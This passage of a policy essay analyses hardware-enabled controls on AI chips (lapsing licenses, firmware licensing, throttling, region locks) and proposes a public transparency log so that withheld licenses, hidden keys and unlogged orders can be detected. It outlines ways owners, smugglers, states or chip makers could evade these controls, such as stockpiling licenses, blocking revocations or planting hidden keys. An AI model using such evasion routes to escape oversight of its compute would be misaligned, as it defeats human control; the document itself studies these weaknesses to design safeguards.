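6. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its task until another license arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a license twice, because an old license does not match a new nonce. The large number of blocks protects against tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the working circuits beside them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

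Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, like the pedal that stops a train if the driver releases it. He argues that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The flexHEG report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a lapsing license the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so they can block an order to stop, but they cannot forge a license to continue.

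The argument for requiring continual permission is strong for smuggled chips. It is weaker for a cluster at a known address whose owner obeys the law, since a plain command would stop it just as well. But a chip maker would probably build the same switch into all its chips, because nobody can tell at the factory which ones will be smuggled. Law-abiding owners would then depend on continual permission too.

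One of Petrie's security goals is to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work. His defenses address stolen and destroyed keys, for instance by requiring several parties to sign together and storing backups in different places. He leaves open how authorizers should decide, and none of these defenses would expose an authorizer that keeps its key safe but declines to sign.

Ansari rates such off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie expects the hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and new chips to take even longer to replace the old ones.

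### Offline licensing through firmware

A simpler version could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), by the same researcher, describes a minimal form of *offline licensing*, an idea from two earlier reports. The chip reads its license from a small file and can check it without a network connection. The file identifies one chip and contains a license number and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

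The chip checks that the file contains the chip's identity number, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator signed the file. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. A firmware update could add the system to chips already sold if they can reject altered or outdated firmware and have memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Public documents suggest that the H100 meets both requirements. The system's weakness is physical attack, which the later design addresses with its thousands of blocks.

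The two designs differ in how quickly a refusal takes effect. Under the firmware design, a regulator can issue several licenses in advance and an owner can save them. Petrie treats this stockpiling as an attack, and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. But a stockpile also protects an honest owner against a wrongful refusal. The embedded design removes most of that protection, because each license is tied to one nonce and can't be saved for later, and the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A cluster that restarts after a power cut needs new licenses immediately, so a hostile authorizer could time its refusal for that moment.

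The designs also differ in how owners ask for permission. In the embedded design, every license is a response to a nonce from a chip, so there is always a request. In the basic firmware design, owners collect the identity numbers of their chips and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. An official could ignore such a request and later deny having received it.

### Making a withheld license visible

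In the hypothetical case, the official drops a company from the monthly renewals, and a log of commands would not record this. A log of every license issued would be better, because it would show renewals for other companies and none for this one. But licenses also lapse when companies retire old chips. If a million chips last five years each, about 550 retire on an average day. A monitor would see the same gap whether the agency had cut off the company or the company had scrapped its old chips.

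The log therefore also needs to record the owner's requests. Each license entry would include an end date, so the public could see when each renewal is due. An owner who wants to renew files a dated request in the log. The authorizer then has a fixed time to issue the license or record a refusal with a reason. If it does neither, the unanswered request is public evidence against it. If the owner never filed a request, the authorizer doesn't have to explain the lapse, which protects an honest authorizer from false accusations.

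Suppose the rules require owners to apply for renewal ten days before a license ends and the agency to answer within five days. The agency would then have missed its deadline five days before the company's chips stopped, early enough for a monitor to give warning and a lawyer to go to court. The agency could still blame its database, but the log would show whether it had renewed other companies' licenses from the same database that week. If licenses lasted half a day, as in one of Petrie's calculations, the warning would come only hours before the chips stopped.

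*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that it is easy to prove that an authority has issued a license, by producing it, but much harder to prove that it has not. The report makes this point about states that want to assure each other that a missing chip is dead, but the company faces the same problem. A dated request shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which can easily point to a license if it issued one.

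This works only if the authorizer cannot intercept requests. If owners had to file through the agency's own portal, the same official could delete the request along with the renewal. Owners would need to write directly to the log, preferably to two logs with different operators.

An open log would also attract false requests. The blocks in Petrie's main design hold no secrets, so an attacker has nothing to extract, but they also cannot sign their nonces. Any 128-bit number looks like a genuine nonce, so anyone could file requests for chips that do not exist. To prevent this, the owner would have to sign each request with a registered key, or the chip could sign with a separate key. Ansari notes that Nvidia already fuses identity keys into the H100 during manufacture.

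An authorizer could also sabotage an owner while appearing to answer requests. It could grant 10¹⁴ cycles instead of 10¹⁵, so that the chip needs a new license after 16 hours instead of a week. It could also reply that the application is under consideration and never decide. The log should therefore record how many cycles each license grants, and record a request as refused if the deadline passes without a decision.

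Petrie's firmware paper suggests that regulators sign the licenses and chip makers distribute them from their existing servers. A maker could then also cause a shutdown by failing to pass on a valid license. Putting the whole license in the log would prevent this, because the owner could download it there. Publishing the licenses would not help thieves, since each one works only for the chip or nonce it specifies.

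When several parties share the authorizer's power, the log should record each party's answer separately, so that readers can tell which ones stayed silent. The firmware paper raises the possibility of requiring two-thirds of a group of regulators to sign each license. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so any four could stop a chip by staying silent, and each could blame the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an arrangement that is safer for owners, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

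### Throttling, rule changes, keys and region locks

Some shutdowns and slowdowns would still begin with an order. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting the L2 cache, a shared memory, to an eighth of its capacity slowed the reading of prompts by 80 percent but hardly affected the writing of answers. Making the delay in reaching the cache eight times as long slowed the writing of answers by 80 percent but hardly affected the reading of prompts.

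An authorizer with such controls could slow a rival company's chatbot without affecting the company's other work, and its engineers might spend weeks looking for a software fault. A log entry containing only the word "throttled" would help them little, so each entry should record the restricted resource, the size of the cut and the expected slowdown for each type of work.

Ma and colleagues envisage two kinds of trigger. One is a cryptographically validated signal from a trusted outside authority, which the log can record like any other order. The other is a detector on the chip itself that recognizes dangerous behavior by an AI model. With a detector, nobody sends an order when the chip slows down, so the log has to contain the detector's rule and every later change to it.

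The log must also record rule changes, because a rule can target someone without naming them. Aarne and Petrie warn that a coalition could pass a rule throttling a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses. To notice this, a monitor needs the full text of the rule and an estimate of how many of each owner's chips it affects. They also propose that each firmware update should expire, perhaps after three months, and that a chip without a newer one should lock down. A missing update would therefore have the same effect as a withheld license, so the calendar of renewals due should include the end date of every rule set.

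The log should also record extensions and exemptions, which can matter as much as restrictions. In one abuse that Aarne and Petrie describe, all the parties sign a stricter update, and one of them secretly extends the old version for its own data centers. The extension does not count as a governance action because no chip directly loses anything, but it gives the cheater an advantage over everyone who obeys the new rule. Someone trying to seize power could do the same for loyal companies.

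Changes to the authorizer's keys need the closest monitoring, because replacing a key changes who the authorizer is. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, places governance authority in the license signing key. The firmware design stores the regulator's public key inside the firmware, so a chip maker could hand control to somebody else through an ordinary-looking update, and the protection against outdated firmware would prevent owners from reinstalling the earlier version. Petrie's later design wires the keys into the circuits, so nobody can change them after manufacture. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, in which case the log should show which key controls which batch.

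Control can also shift without a new key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that take effect once enough designated parties approve them, and an update may change the rules for accepting later ones. A single update could therefore cut the number of required signatures from six to one. The log entry for such a change should state both the old and new requirements.

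Finally, a *region lock* shuts down or restricts a chip outside an approved area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this to counter smuggling. In the flexHEG version, the chip must reach a trusted server, called a landmark, quickly enough to prove it is nearby. Whoever runs the landmarks decides where chips work, and can stop a particular chip by ignoring its signals if they identify it. Anonymous signals would make that harder, but the operator could ignore every signal that doesn't identify its chip. The log should list the approved areas and the landmarks with their keys. It should also record every landmark outage, whether ordered or accidental, because an outage stops any chip that depends on that landmark alone.

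### The fields of an entry

No published proposal appears to specify what an entry in such a log should contain. The following format is a proposal based on the requirements above. The example continues the hypothetical case, assuming the agency records its refusal.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the chips can no longer do, and by how much | Renewal refused; chips stop when their licenses end |
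| Scope | Owner, number of chips, hash of the list of chips | One company; 40,000 chips; hash |
| Legal basis | Law and section, or number of a court order | Emergency order 12, section 4 |
| Authorizer | Key, office, approving officials, serial number | Agency key 3; two named officials; decision 8114 |
| Time | When the authorizer signed, and when the action takes effect | Signed October 2, 09:14; effective October 7, 00:00 |
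| Expiry | When the action ends unless somebody renews it | New decision due October 17 |
| Reason | Category, short explanation, hash of the case file | Suspected breach of license terms; hash |
| Review date | When an outside body must examine the action, and which body | October 10; federal court |

If a log entry states its *legal basis* precisely, software can catch some unlawful orders without judging the evidence. One example of such a law is the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that covers AI systems and not chips. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would let the homeland security secretary order that an AI system capable of catastrophic harm be slowed or shut down. The secretary would have to consult two other officials, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An entry citing such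 a law could give the date of each consultation, and a monitor would detect any missing date.

The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it also applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and, for an operator who offers the system to others, only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An order under the bill against a small firm that supplies opposition newspapers would therefore be suspect on its face. But defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, so few owners would risk ignoring one they believed was unlawful.

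The *authorizer* field names people as well as a key, because a key identifies only the office that acted. The serial number comes from Aarne and Petrie's remedy for secret extensions. They suggest keeping each party's private key inside a secure processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not produce conflicting updates, though they leave the details of the processor to further research. If decisions 8114 and 8116 are in the log and 8115 is not, somebody has signed a decision without publishing it.

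A signer could backdate a decision to make it look older than the complaint that prompted it. The log operator's own timestamp limits this, because the signer would have to explain why a decision dated October 2 didn't reach the log until October 20.

The *expiry* field works differently for orders and refusals. A throttling order can carry an end date, which the chip enforces by returning to full speed. An end date on a refusal can't turn the chip back on, because the chip stays off until somebody signs a new license. The date can only set a deadline for a new decision, and a monitor has to check that the authorizer meets it.

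The *action* field should also record what the owner can still do with the chip, because some designs would allow limited use after a license ends. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which the chip drops to 1 percent of its performance. A 100-day training run would then take 27 years, so for a large AI developer this is effectively a shutdown. The flexHEG reports propose a less restrictive fallback, a baseline set of rules that would always allow small-scale computing and certain approved programs.

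An official can lie in the *reason* field, but the hash of the case file commits the agency to the evidence it had at the time, because the hash won't match if the agency later improves the file. The *review date* should be set by a legal maximum, not chosen by the authorizer. In the hypothetical case, the election takes place in the fourth week, and an agency free to choose would schedule the review for the fifth, after the vote. Governments will want to hide the reason and sometimes the scope. A *sealed entry*, whose existence is public but whose contents are hidden, could let them do so for a time.

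### The number of entries and what they reveal

The number of entries the log must hold depends on whether it records every license separately. In a footnote, Petrie describes a large system with a million chips, 1,000 security blocks per chip, and two licenses per block per day.

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 billion licenses a day
2 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 licenses a second

Over five years this comes to about 3.65 trillion licenses. Petrie gives the total as 36 trillion, but his own factors multiply to about a tenth of that. The error does not weaken his argument, because he uses the total only to show that two nonces are very unlikely to match, and fewer licenses make a match even less likely.

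At 200 bytes each, 2 billion entries a day would add 400 gigabytes to the log daily. In a little over four months it would outgrow SSLMate's 51-terabyte database of certificate logs. Few independent monitors could afford to read it. They would also learn almost nothing from the extra detail, since an authorizer has little reason to license 999 blocks on a chip and refuse the last.

One batched entry per chip reduces the load a thousandfold, to 2 million entries a day or about 23 a second. The entry would contain a single hash covering all the chip's nonces for that renewal. Publishing only the hash would also keep the log from exposing stolen data. Petrie acknowledges that sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces may raise fears of leaks, especially in data centers with no internet connection. A sabotaged chip could disguise stolen data as random numbers, and publishing the nonces would make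 that data available to anyone in the world.

Entries for individual chips would still reveal a lot about the chips' owner. Competitors and foreign intelligence services could count the chips in a cluster, watch it grow and see how many failed. In the embedded design, licenses run down with each operation, so the frequency of requests would show how heavily the chips were being used. Replacing the identity numbers with pseudonyms would not help much, because chips in the same cluster tend to start up together and their requests would arrive together.

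The alternative is one entry per order, covering all the chips the decision applies to. If 200 owners held the million chips and each renewed twice a day, the log would receive 400 license entries a day, few enough for a person to read. But an order covering many chips can hide unequal treatment. For example, an agency might renew the licenses of "the company's cluster" but leave out the 3,000 chips that serve a newspaper.

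Merkle trees can make this detectable without publishing the list of chips. The owner arranges the identity numbers of its chips in a tree, adds a random value so that nobody can guess the contents, and puts only the root in its request. If the authorizer approves every chip, it repeats the same root in the license entry. Leaving out even one chip changes the root, so any monitor can see the mismatch. The owner can then prove which chips are missing by revealing only their part of the tree. The components already exist, but nobody appears to have tested this combination on chips.

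Per-order entries with matching roots therefore seem the better choice for routine renewals, which would make up nearly all the traffic. These entries could omit the exact number of chips. The log could include it only when the authorizer refuses, throttles or disables something, because the public then needs to know how large the action is. The timing of requests would still reveal some information, because chips in the embedded design need new licenses after every restart. An unscheduled request would suggest that a cluster had lost power or that its owner had shut it down for repairs.

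## Making chips act only on logged orders

A law can require officials to log every governance action, but an official who wants to hide one will leave it out, and any penalty comes only after somebody proves that the unlogged act took place. Web certificates offer a better model. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, so a certificate authority that skips the log has nothing useful to sell. A chip could likewise ignore any order that arrives without proof that it is in the public log, so an official would have to publish the order or give up on it.

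Requiring chips to act only on logged orders works for disabling, throttling and rule changes, because each begins with an order. Withholding a license involves no order, so the chip has nothing to check, and most of the difficulty in the design comes from that case.

### From the order to the chip

No published design appears to describe such a check for AI chips. The sequence below combines steps from existing software logs with the flexHEG procedure for approving updates.

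1. The authorizer writes and signs the order and submits it to the log.
2. The log operator adds the order to the tree and signs a new tree head.
3. Witnesses confirm that the new tree head extends the last one they signed, and countersign it.
4. The authorizer puts the order, its inclusion proof and the countersigned tree head into one file and sends it to the chip. A courier with a memory stick will do, because the chip can check the file without a network connection.
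5. The chip checks the authorizer's signature against a stored key.
6. The chip hashes the order, combines the result with the hashes in the inclusion proof, and compares the root it gets with the root in the tree head.
7. The chip checks the log operator's signature and counts the valid countersignatures from witnesses whose keys it stores.
8. If there are enough countersignatures, and the order has a higher serial number than the last one, the chip obeys.

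In step 6, the chip must hash the order it is about to obey rather than accept a hash sent with it. Otherwise, an attacker could attach the proof for a harmless order to a harmful one. Step 7 guards against a split view, because an operator who builds a private tree for one victim's chips must get enough witnesses to sign it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program that counts the signatures on a firmware update. Its inputs are the update, the signatures, a list of authorized signers and a required number *k*. The program skips any signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted, and accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures. The same program would count witnesses' countersignatures if the list included the witnesses' keys.

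The file would be small. For a log of a billion entries, the inclusion proof takes 960 bytes. Five signatures (one from the authorizer, one from the operator and three from witnesses) add 320 bytes in Ed25519, a common scheme with 64-byte signatures. In ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard whose smallest signatures take 2,420 bytes, they add about 12 kilobytes. Even the larger file would be trivial for a data center, but checking the file might be awkward for the tiny security blocks in Petrie's off-switch, which would need extra circuits for hashing and room for the witnesses' keys. The check would fit more easily in a *guarantee processor*, the separate secure processor that flexHEG designs add to an AI chip to enforce rules on it.

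An inclusion proof shows that the order's hash is in the tree, but not that the operator lets anyone read the order. Ordinary witnesses never look at entries, so they would not notice if the operator published the hash but withheld the text. The rules for a chip log could require witnesses to hold a full copy of the new entries before countersigning. Witnesses would then have more data to download and store, but the load would be manageable for a log with a few hundred entries a day.

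### Software that refuses unlogged items

Programmers who use the language Go already depend on a check of this kind. Go programs consist largely of *modules*, packages of code that other people publish. *Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) proposed a public database with a hash for every version of every public module, so that nobody could slip in altered code when a programmer first adds a module or upgrades one. According to The Go Blog, the language's standard tool checks both an inclusion proof and a consistency proof before it records a new hash. To give one programmer altered code, a server would have to put that code's hash in the public log. The check establishes that everyone gets the same code, but not that the code is safe. A similar check on chips would prevent an authorizer from quietly sending one company a harsher set of rules.

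Developers who use Sigstore, a free service for signing software, upload a signature to its log, Rekor, and get back an inclusion proof. The upload takes a few seconds because the new version of Rekor processes entries in batches. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises developers to store the proof alongside the software, so that users' tools can check it without contacting the log again. An order to a chip would carry its proof in the same way.

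That version is in production, but Sigstore has dropped its plan to make it the default because the change would break older software that checks signatures. The move to quantum-resistant signatures will also break such software, and Sigstore may prefer to disrupt its users only once. Nvidia has adopted the new version for one of its projects, AICR, according to its *Rekor v2 Signing*. The largest maker of AI chips therefore has some experience with public logs, though for its software and not for orders to its chips.

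The most ambitious precedent is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024. Its servers handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Each server hashes the code it runs and signs the hash with a key held in secure hardware, a process called *attestation*. The user's phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose code matches a release in a public append-only log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it released a relevant update, so outsiders may have only the hash for up to three months. The published software includes the secure processor's firmware and the bootloader, which starts the machine.

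In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* treats every component, from firmware to applications, as subject to public inspection. This appears to be the closest working example of firmware transparency on the kind of hardware that governments want to control. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so that no single vendor can vouch for a compromised machine. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

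In Apple's system, the phone runs the check for its user, and a server that fails the check doesn't receive the request. An AI chip would instead have to check orders directed at itself. Apple also writes the software for both the phones and the servers, so it could in principle remove the check from the phones with an update. A chip maker that is also the authorizer would have the same power over its chips.

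All these checks depend on code without mistakes, and two failures in 2026 show how hard that is to achieve. In July, OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described a flaw in one of Sigstore's tools. If a user required proof from several logs, an attacker who controlled just one could get around the requirement. The second flaw was in the Go tool's own log check, which failed to verify parts of the tree properly. OSV's *GO-2026-6179* lists all versions before the fix as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56865 golang.org/x/mod/sumdb/tlog* (2026), dated August, rates the severity of what appears to be the same flaw as "high". Go's developers fixed it with an update, but if the check had been a circuit in a chip, the flaw would have lasted as long as the chip.

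### When no message arrives

If a chip receives nothing, it cannot determine why. The authorizer may have sent nothing, the owner may have blocked the message, or somebody may have cut a cable. The designer has to decide in advance what the chip does in all three cases.

A chip could be designed to run until it receives a logged revocation, so that no authorizer could disable it in secret. But an owner could block the revocation by disconnecting the chip from the network, and a smuggler could still train models on it because a training run doesn't need the internet. Alternatively, the chip could stop whenever its license runs out. Disconnecting it would then not help the owner, but the authorizer could disable the chip by not renewing the license. Requiring licenses to be logged doesn't prevent this, because the requirement applies only to licenses the authorizer grants.

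#### Grace periods

A chip could keep working for a fixed time after its license ends. In the hypothetical case, a 30-day grace period would have carried the company past the election, which fell in the fourth week. A smuggler would gain the same 30 days, but only once, and they amount to 1.6 percent of a five-year working life. A grace period is therefore a small concession if the purpose is to make stolen chips worthless. But it is a serious weakness if the purpose is to stop a dangerous training run immediately, because the owner could block the order and keep training for a month.

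Petrie recommends licenses that last for days so that, if a network fails, engineers have time to repair it or to deliver licenses by satellite link or on a storage device.

An owner must not be able to use the same grace period twice. The blocks in Petrie's main design lose their stored data when the power goes off, so a restart would either cancel the grace period or begin a new one. He describes a variant with *antifuses*, tiny links that a pulse of high voltage changes permanently. Each license uses up one antifuse, and about 2,000 are enough for daily licenses over five years. One more antifuse could record that the chip has used its grace period. The pulse comes from a source outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that source, so the block would have to confirm the change before letting the chip continue.

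#### Automatic renewal unless a revocation is logged

A more thorough remedy removes the authorizer from routine renewals, so that no official has to approve them. The log operator would maintain a sparse Merkle tree of revoked chips, like the one Laurie and Kasper proposed for certificates, and publish a new, witnessed tree head every hour. The owner would download the latest tree head and a proof that its chip has not been revoked. The chip would check both and keep running for another week.

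An isolated chip would stop within a week, because it needs a recent tree head. The owner of a revoked chip has no valid proof that it wasn't revoked, and cannot forge one. To stop one company's chips, the authorizer would have to put a revocation in the log. Refusing to publish tree heads would stop everyone's chips at once, including those of loyal companies, so the authorizer could not pass it off as a problem at one company. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute on a similar principle, *non-targetability*, which holds that an attacker should be unable to target one user without a broad attack that others are likely to notice.

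The operator could still mark a chip as revoked in the tree without logging a revocation. The short consistency proofs of an ordinary log do not cover a tree sorted by chip. The usual solution is a *log-backed map*, in which an ordinary log records each change in order and anyone can replay the changes to calculate what the sorted tree should contain. Apple uses one for the encryption keys of iMessage users. A false mark would still stop the chip, but every monitor that replayed the log would find the discrepancy.

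Automatic renewal has two serious drawbacks. First, a regulator can revoke only the chips it knows are missing, so smugglers could use stolen chips until somebody noticed the theft. Under ordinary licensing, the regulator can refuse to renew any chip whose owner cannot show where it is. Second, the log would become a single point of failure for the whole country's AI. Sigstore aims to keep its public log available 99.5 percent of the time, which allows 44 hours of outage a year. Chips with a one-week renewal period could keep running through that, but a cyberattack on the log or its witnesses could cause a longer outage. Several logs with different operators would help, provided that the chip accepts a tree head from any of them and that a revocation counts only once it is in all of them. Otherwise an owner could pick a log that had not yet recorded the revocation.

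This scheme also needs a trustworthy clock, so that no one can renew the license repeatedly with an old tree head. A guarantee processor could have such a clock, but Petrie's blocks only count operations, so they could not detect a stale tree head.

### Licenses from any one of several states

Aarne and Petrie propose letting any one of several major states license a chip, so that no single state could block a license by refusing it. In the hypothetical case, the company could have applied to a friendly foreign government when its own country's agency failed to answer. The home government could make it a crime to use a foreign license, but it would have to do so openly, and the seizure would no longer be covert.

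The arrangement makes wrongful refusals less likely and wrongful approvals more likely. Suppose three states decide independently, and each would wrongly refuse a given owner one time in ten. All three would refuse only one time in a thousand. But if each would also wrongly approve a smuggler one time in ten, at least one would approve 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). In practice, governments do not decide independently. Close allies might refuse together as a favor, and a rival state might license chips just to annoy the state that wants them stopped.

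For export controls, the group could not include the country the controls target, since that country would license every smuggled chip itself. To keep American chips out of China, for example, every state in the group would have to want them kept out. Those states would probably be allies, so their consent would be a weaker safeguard for an owner they all dislike. A company that survives on a single foreign license is also at the mercy of the state that issued it.

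Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite arrangement for changes to the rules, requiring every approving state to sign. Because each set of rules expires, one state could refuse to sign a new set and let everyone's chips lock down. They worry most about a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. Letting a single state extend the current rules removes that threat, but a state could then secretly extend them to escape a stricter update. Requiring a majority instead would let two states out of three coerce the third.

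The log makes the single-signature option much safer. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip running on a secret extension cannot detect that a newer update exists. If chips accepted only logged extensions, the other states would see any extension as soon as it took effect. They could not cancel it, but they could respond by issuing their own.

### Computation that nobody can block

An owner is best protected when doing computing that needs no permission. The flexHEG reports call the rules that allow such computing a *baseline ruleset* and compare them to a bill of rights. If a chip's license or rules expire, the chip falls back to the baseline instead of stopping. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers two kinds of permitted use.

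The first permitted use is any work on a small cluster. The chip would have to confirm that the cluster is below a certain size and has too little outside bandwidth to serve as part of a bigger one. Blocking small-scale work would achieve little, since anyone determined to do it can find unrestricted chips elsewhere. The second is running programs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular AI model with particular safeguards. If the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that serve AI to the public could run without a license, and only developers would have to apply for one.

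If the company's models had been on the approved list in the hypothetical case, the missing renewal would not have interrupted the opposition party or the newspapers. The company would still have lost the ability to train new models, but that loss would not have silenced anyone before an election.

A permanent right also makes mistakes permanent. Nobody can force an owner to replace a faulty baseline, so any loophole in it would stay open for the life of the chip. An approved model might also prove dangerous years later, and nobody could revoke the approval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a simpler baseline, in which the chip always runs but at reduced speed, yet finds that even this speed is hard to choose. A high speed would weaken the authority's control, and a very low one would be almost the same as no baseline.

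Aarne and Petrie expect baselines to be technically very challenging in early versions of the hardware. Baselines are also politically difficult because the people with the power to set the rules have little reason to limit themselves. A baseline is therefore most likely to be adopted before anyone holds the power it would restrict, or as a concession to persuade several states to join a shared system.

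### Sites with no outgoing connection

Some owners keep their most sensitive AI systems *air-gapped*, with no connection to any outside network. A *data diode*, a device that physically lets data flow in but not out, could still bring in tree heads and licenses. Davidad suggests that satellites could continuously broadcast signed data, which a site would receive with an antenna and pass through a diode. He suggests this for location checks and rule updates, but it would suit tree heads equally well, because they are identical for everyone and reveal nothing about who receives them. Sending one tree head of roughly 400 bytes every ten minutes would take less than 60 kilobytes a day. With automatic renewal, the satellite could also send the whole list of revoked chips. A list of 10,000 chips would take 320 kilobytes, and a computer at the site could calculate the proofs.

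Petrie's main design works poorly with a diode, because every block has to send out a random nonce before it can receive a license. His antifuse variant would work better because its nonce is the block's identity number joined to a count of the licenses it has used, so an authorizer can work out the next nonce without receiving anything from the site. The owner would still have to file its renewal request in the log from outside the site.

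An air-gapped chip also cannot check online whether a tree head is the latest. It would have to compare the date on the witnesses' countersignatures with its own clock and reject any tree head that is too old. Jamming the antenna would eventually stop the chip, so the site would need a second way to receive tree heads, even if that is only a guard carrying in a memory stick.

### Ten-minute updates and the merge delay

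The original certificate logs, with their one-day merge delay, would have been too slow for the policy updates that Davidad wants about every ten minutes. If chips acted on a promise of inclusion, a whole day's updates could take effect before the public saw any of them. Requiring an inclusion proof instead makes the authorizer wait until the entry is public. With newer logs, that wait is a minute or less.

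Even if an order is logged promptly, owners have no time to object if it takes effect ten minutes later. The chip could enforce a notice period by ignoring an ordinary order until, say, 48 hours after the witnesses dated their countersignatures. An emergency order could take effect immediately but lapse after a week unless the authorizer logged a new one. Officials would be tempted to call every order an emergency, though the log would show each time they did. An owner with bad intentions could use the 48 hours to copy a model elsewhere, so the notice period suits disputes over paperwork better than suspected sabotage.

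### Keys and algorithms that outlast their logs

A chip may work for five years or more, and many logs do not last that long. Aas announced that Let's Encrypt would stop adding entries to its older logs on November 30, 2025, three months before shutting them down. Sigstore plans to replace each Rekor log with a new one at a new address, and tells developers never to hard-code the address. A chip with one log's key wired into its circuits could become impossible to control or license when that log closed.

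The chip therefore needs a changeable list of accepted logs and witnesses, and whoever changes it could substitute a log and witnesses run by allies. A reasonable rule is that the chip accepts a change only if it appears in the old log with countersignatures from enough of the old witnesses. Davidad's provision for a quorum that can change its own membership works on the same principle. A chip that spent two years in a warehouse would have to process every change it missed, in order, so somebody would have to preserve the logs that had since closed.

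Cryptographic algorithms can also weaken over time. Websites and software makers once widely used 1024-bit RSA, a signature and encryption scheme whose keys are now too short to be safe. NIST, the US standards agency, has not allowed federal agencies to generate signatures with it since the end of 2013. The schemes that designers choose for chips today could weaken in the same way. Someone who could forge licenses could then unlock every smuggled chip, and an authorizer who could forge countersignatures could build a private log that chips accept as public.

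Sigsum, a minimal log for software signatures, supports only one signature scheme and one hash function because fewer options make the code simpler and safer. That is sensible for software that its users can replace quickly. A chip would be safer if it required two signatures on every tree head, one of them quantum-resistant, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. Accepting either signature would be worse than having only one scheme, because an attacker could choose the weaker one.

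Petrie would go further and include some blocks that rely on a secret shared with the authorizer, or on no cryptography at all. These blocks would still work after a mathematical breakthrough, but they don't suit a public log, because outsiders don't have the secret and could not tell whether a logged license is genuine. An authorizer could publish an invalid license, which the chip would reject, and appear to have granted the renewal.

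If the log check were in firmware, engineers could repair it, as Go's developers repaired theirs, but the chip maker could also remove it, since the maker signs the firmware. A small permanent circuit could refuse any firmware update that is not in the log. The maker could then remove the check only by publishing the update that did so. The circuit would have to be simple enough to get right the first time, because it could not be changed later.

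Firmware is also much quicker to deploy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build new security hardware into all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in January 2027, chips with the new hardware would replace the older ones sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

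### Ways around the check

A log-dependent chip can reject an unlogged order only if it arrives as signed data. A government can also cut off a data center's electricity or send police there. It can threaten the operator's other contracts or arrest an executive, and the operator may then switch off the chips itself and call the outage maintenance. None of this requires a log entry. These methods involve more people than deleting a renewal does, so they are harder, though not impossible, to keep secret.

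A hidden key would be harder to detect. A chip maker could build in a second key whose orders bypass the log, and the chip would pass every public test until somebody used that key. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) observes that attestation cannot guarantee that the hardware producing it is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and note that weaknesses in physical defenses might be even harder to spot.

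Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to look for unauthorized changes. This would help against a saboteur at the factory if the auditors have a trustworthy design for comparison. For states that do not trust each other, Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, that locks down whenever their outputs differ. This would prevent either bloc from using a backdoor to escape the rules, but a bloc could still use one to stop the chip by making its own processor give a single wrong output.

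## Watching the log and finding unlogged actions

A monitor that reads the log can find only the wrongful actions recorded in it, such as a throttling order that cites a repealed law. To find unlogged actions, someone has to compare the log with what happened to the machines and look for chips that stopped or slowed down without a matching entry. This comparison could expose a hidden key, an undelivered license or an operator acting under threat. It is much harder than reading the log, because AI chips often fail on their own.

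### Reading the entries

Software can do most of the reading. It can flag an unanswered renewal request, a gap in the serial numbers, a chip list whose root doesn't match the owner's, or an order with no review date. An ordinary laptop could run these tests on a log with a few hundred entries a day.

Selective enforcement is harder to spot, because each entry may look valid on its own. Suppose that 20 of the 200 licensed owners supply opposition parties or newspapers, and that the agency refuses three renewals in a month, all to firms among those 20. If politics played no part, the probability of this would be

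(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.0009

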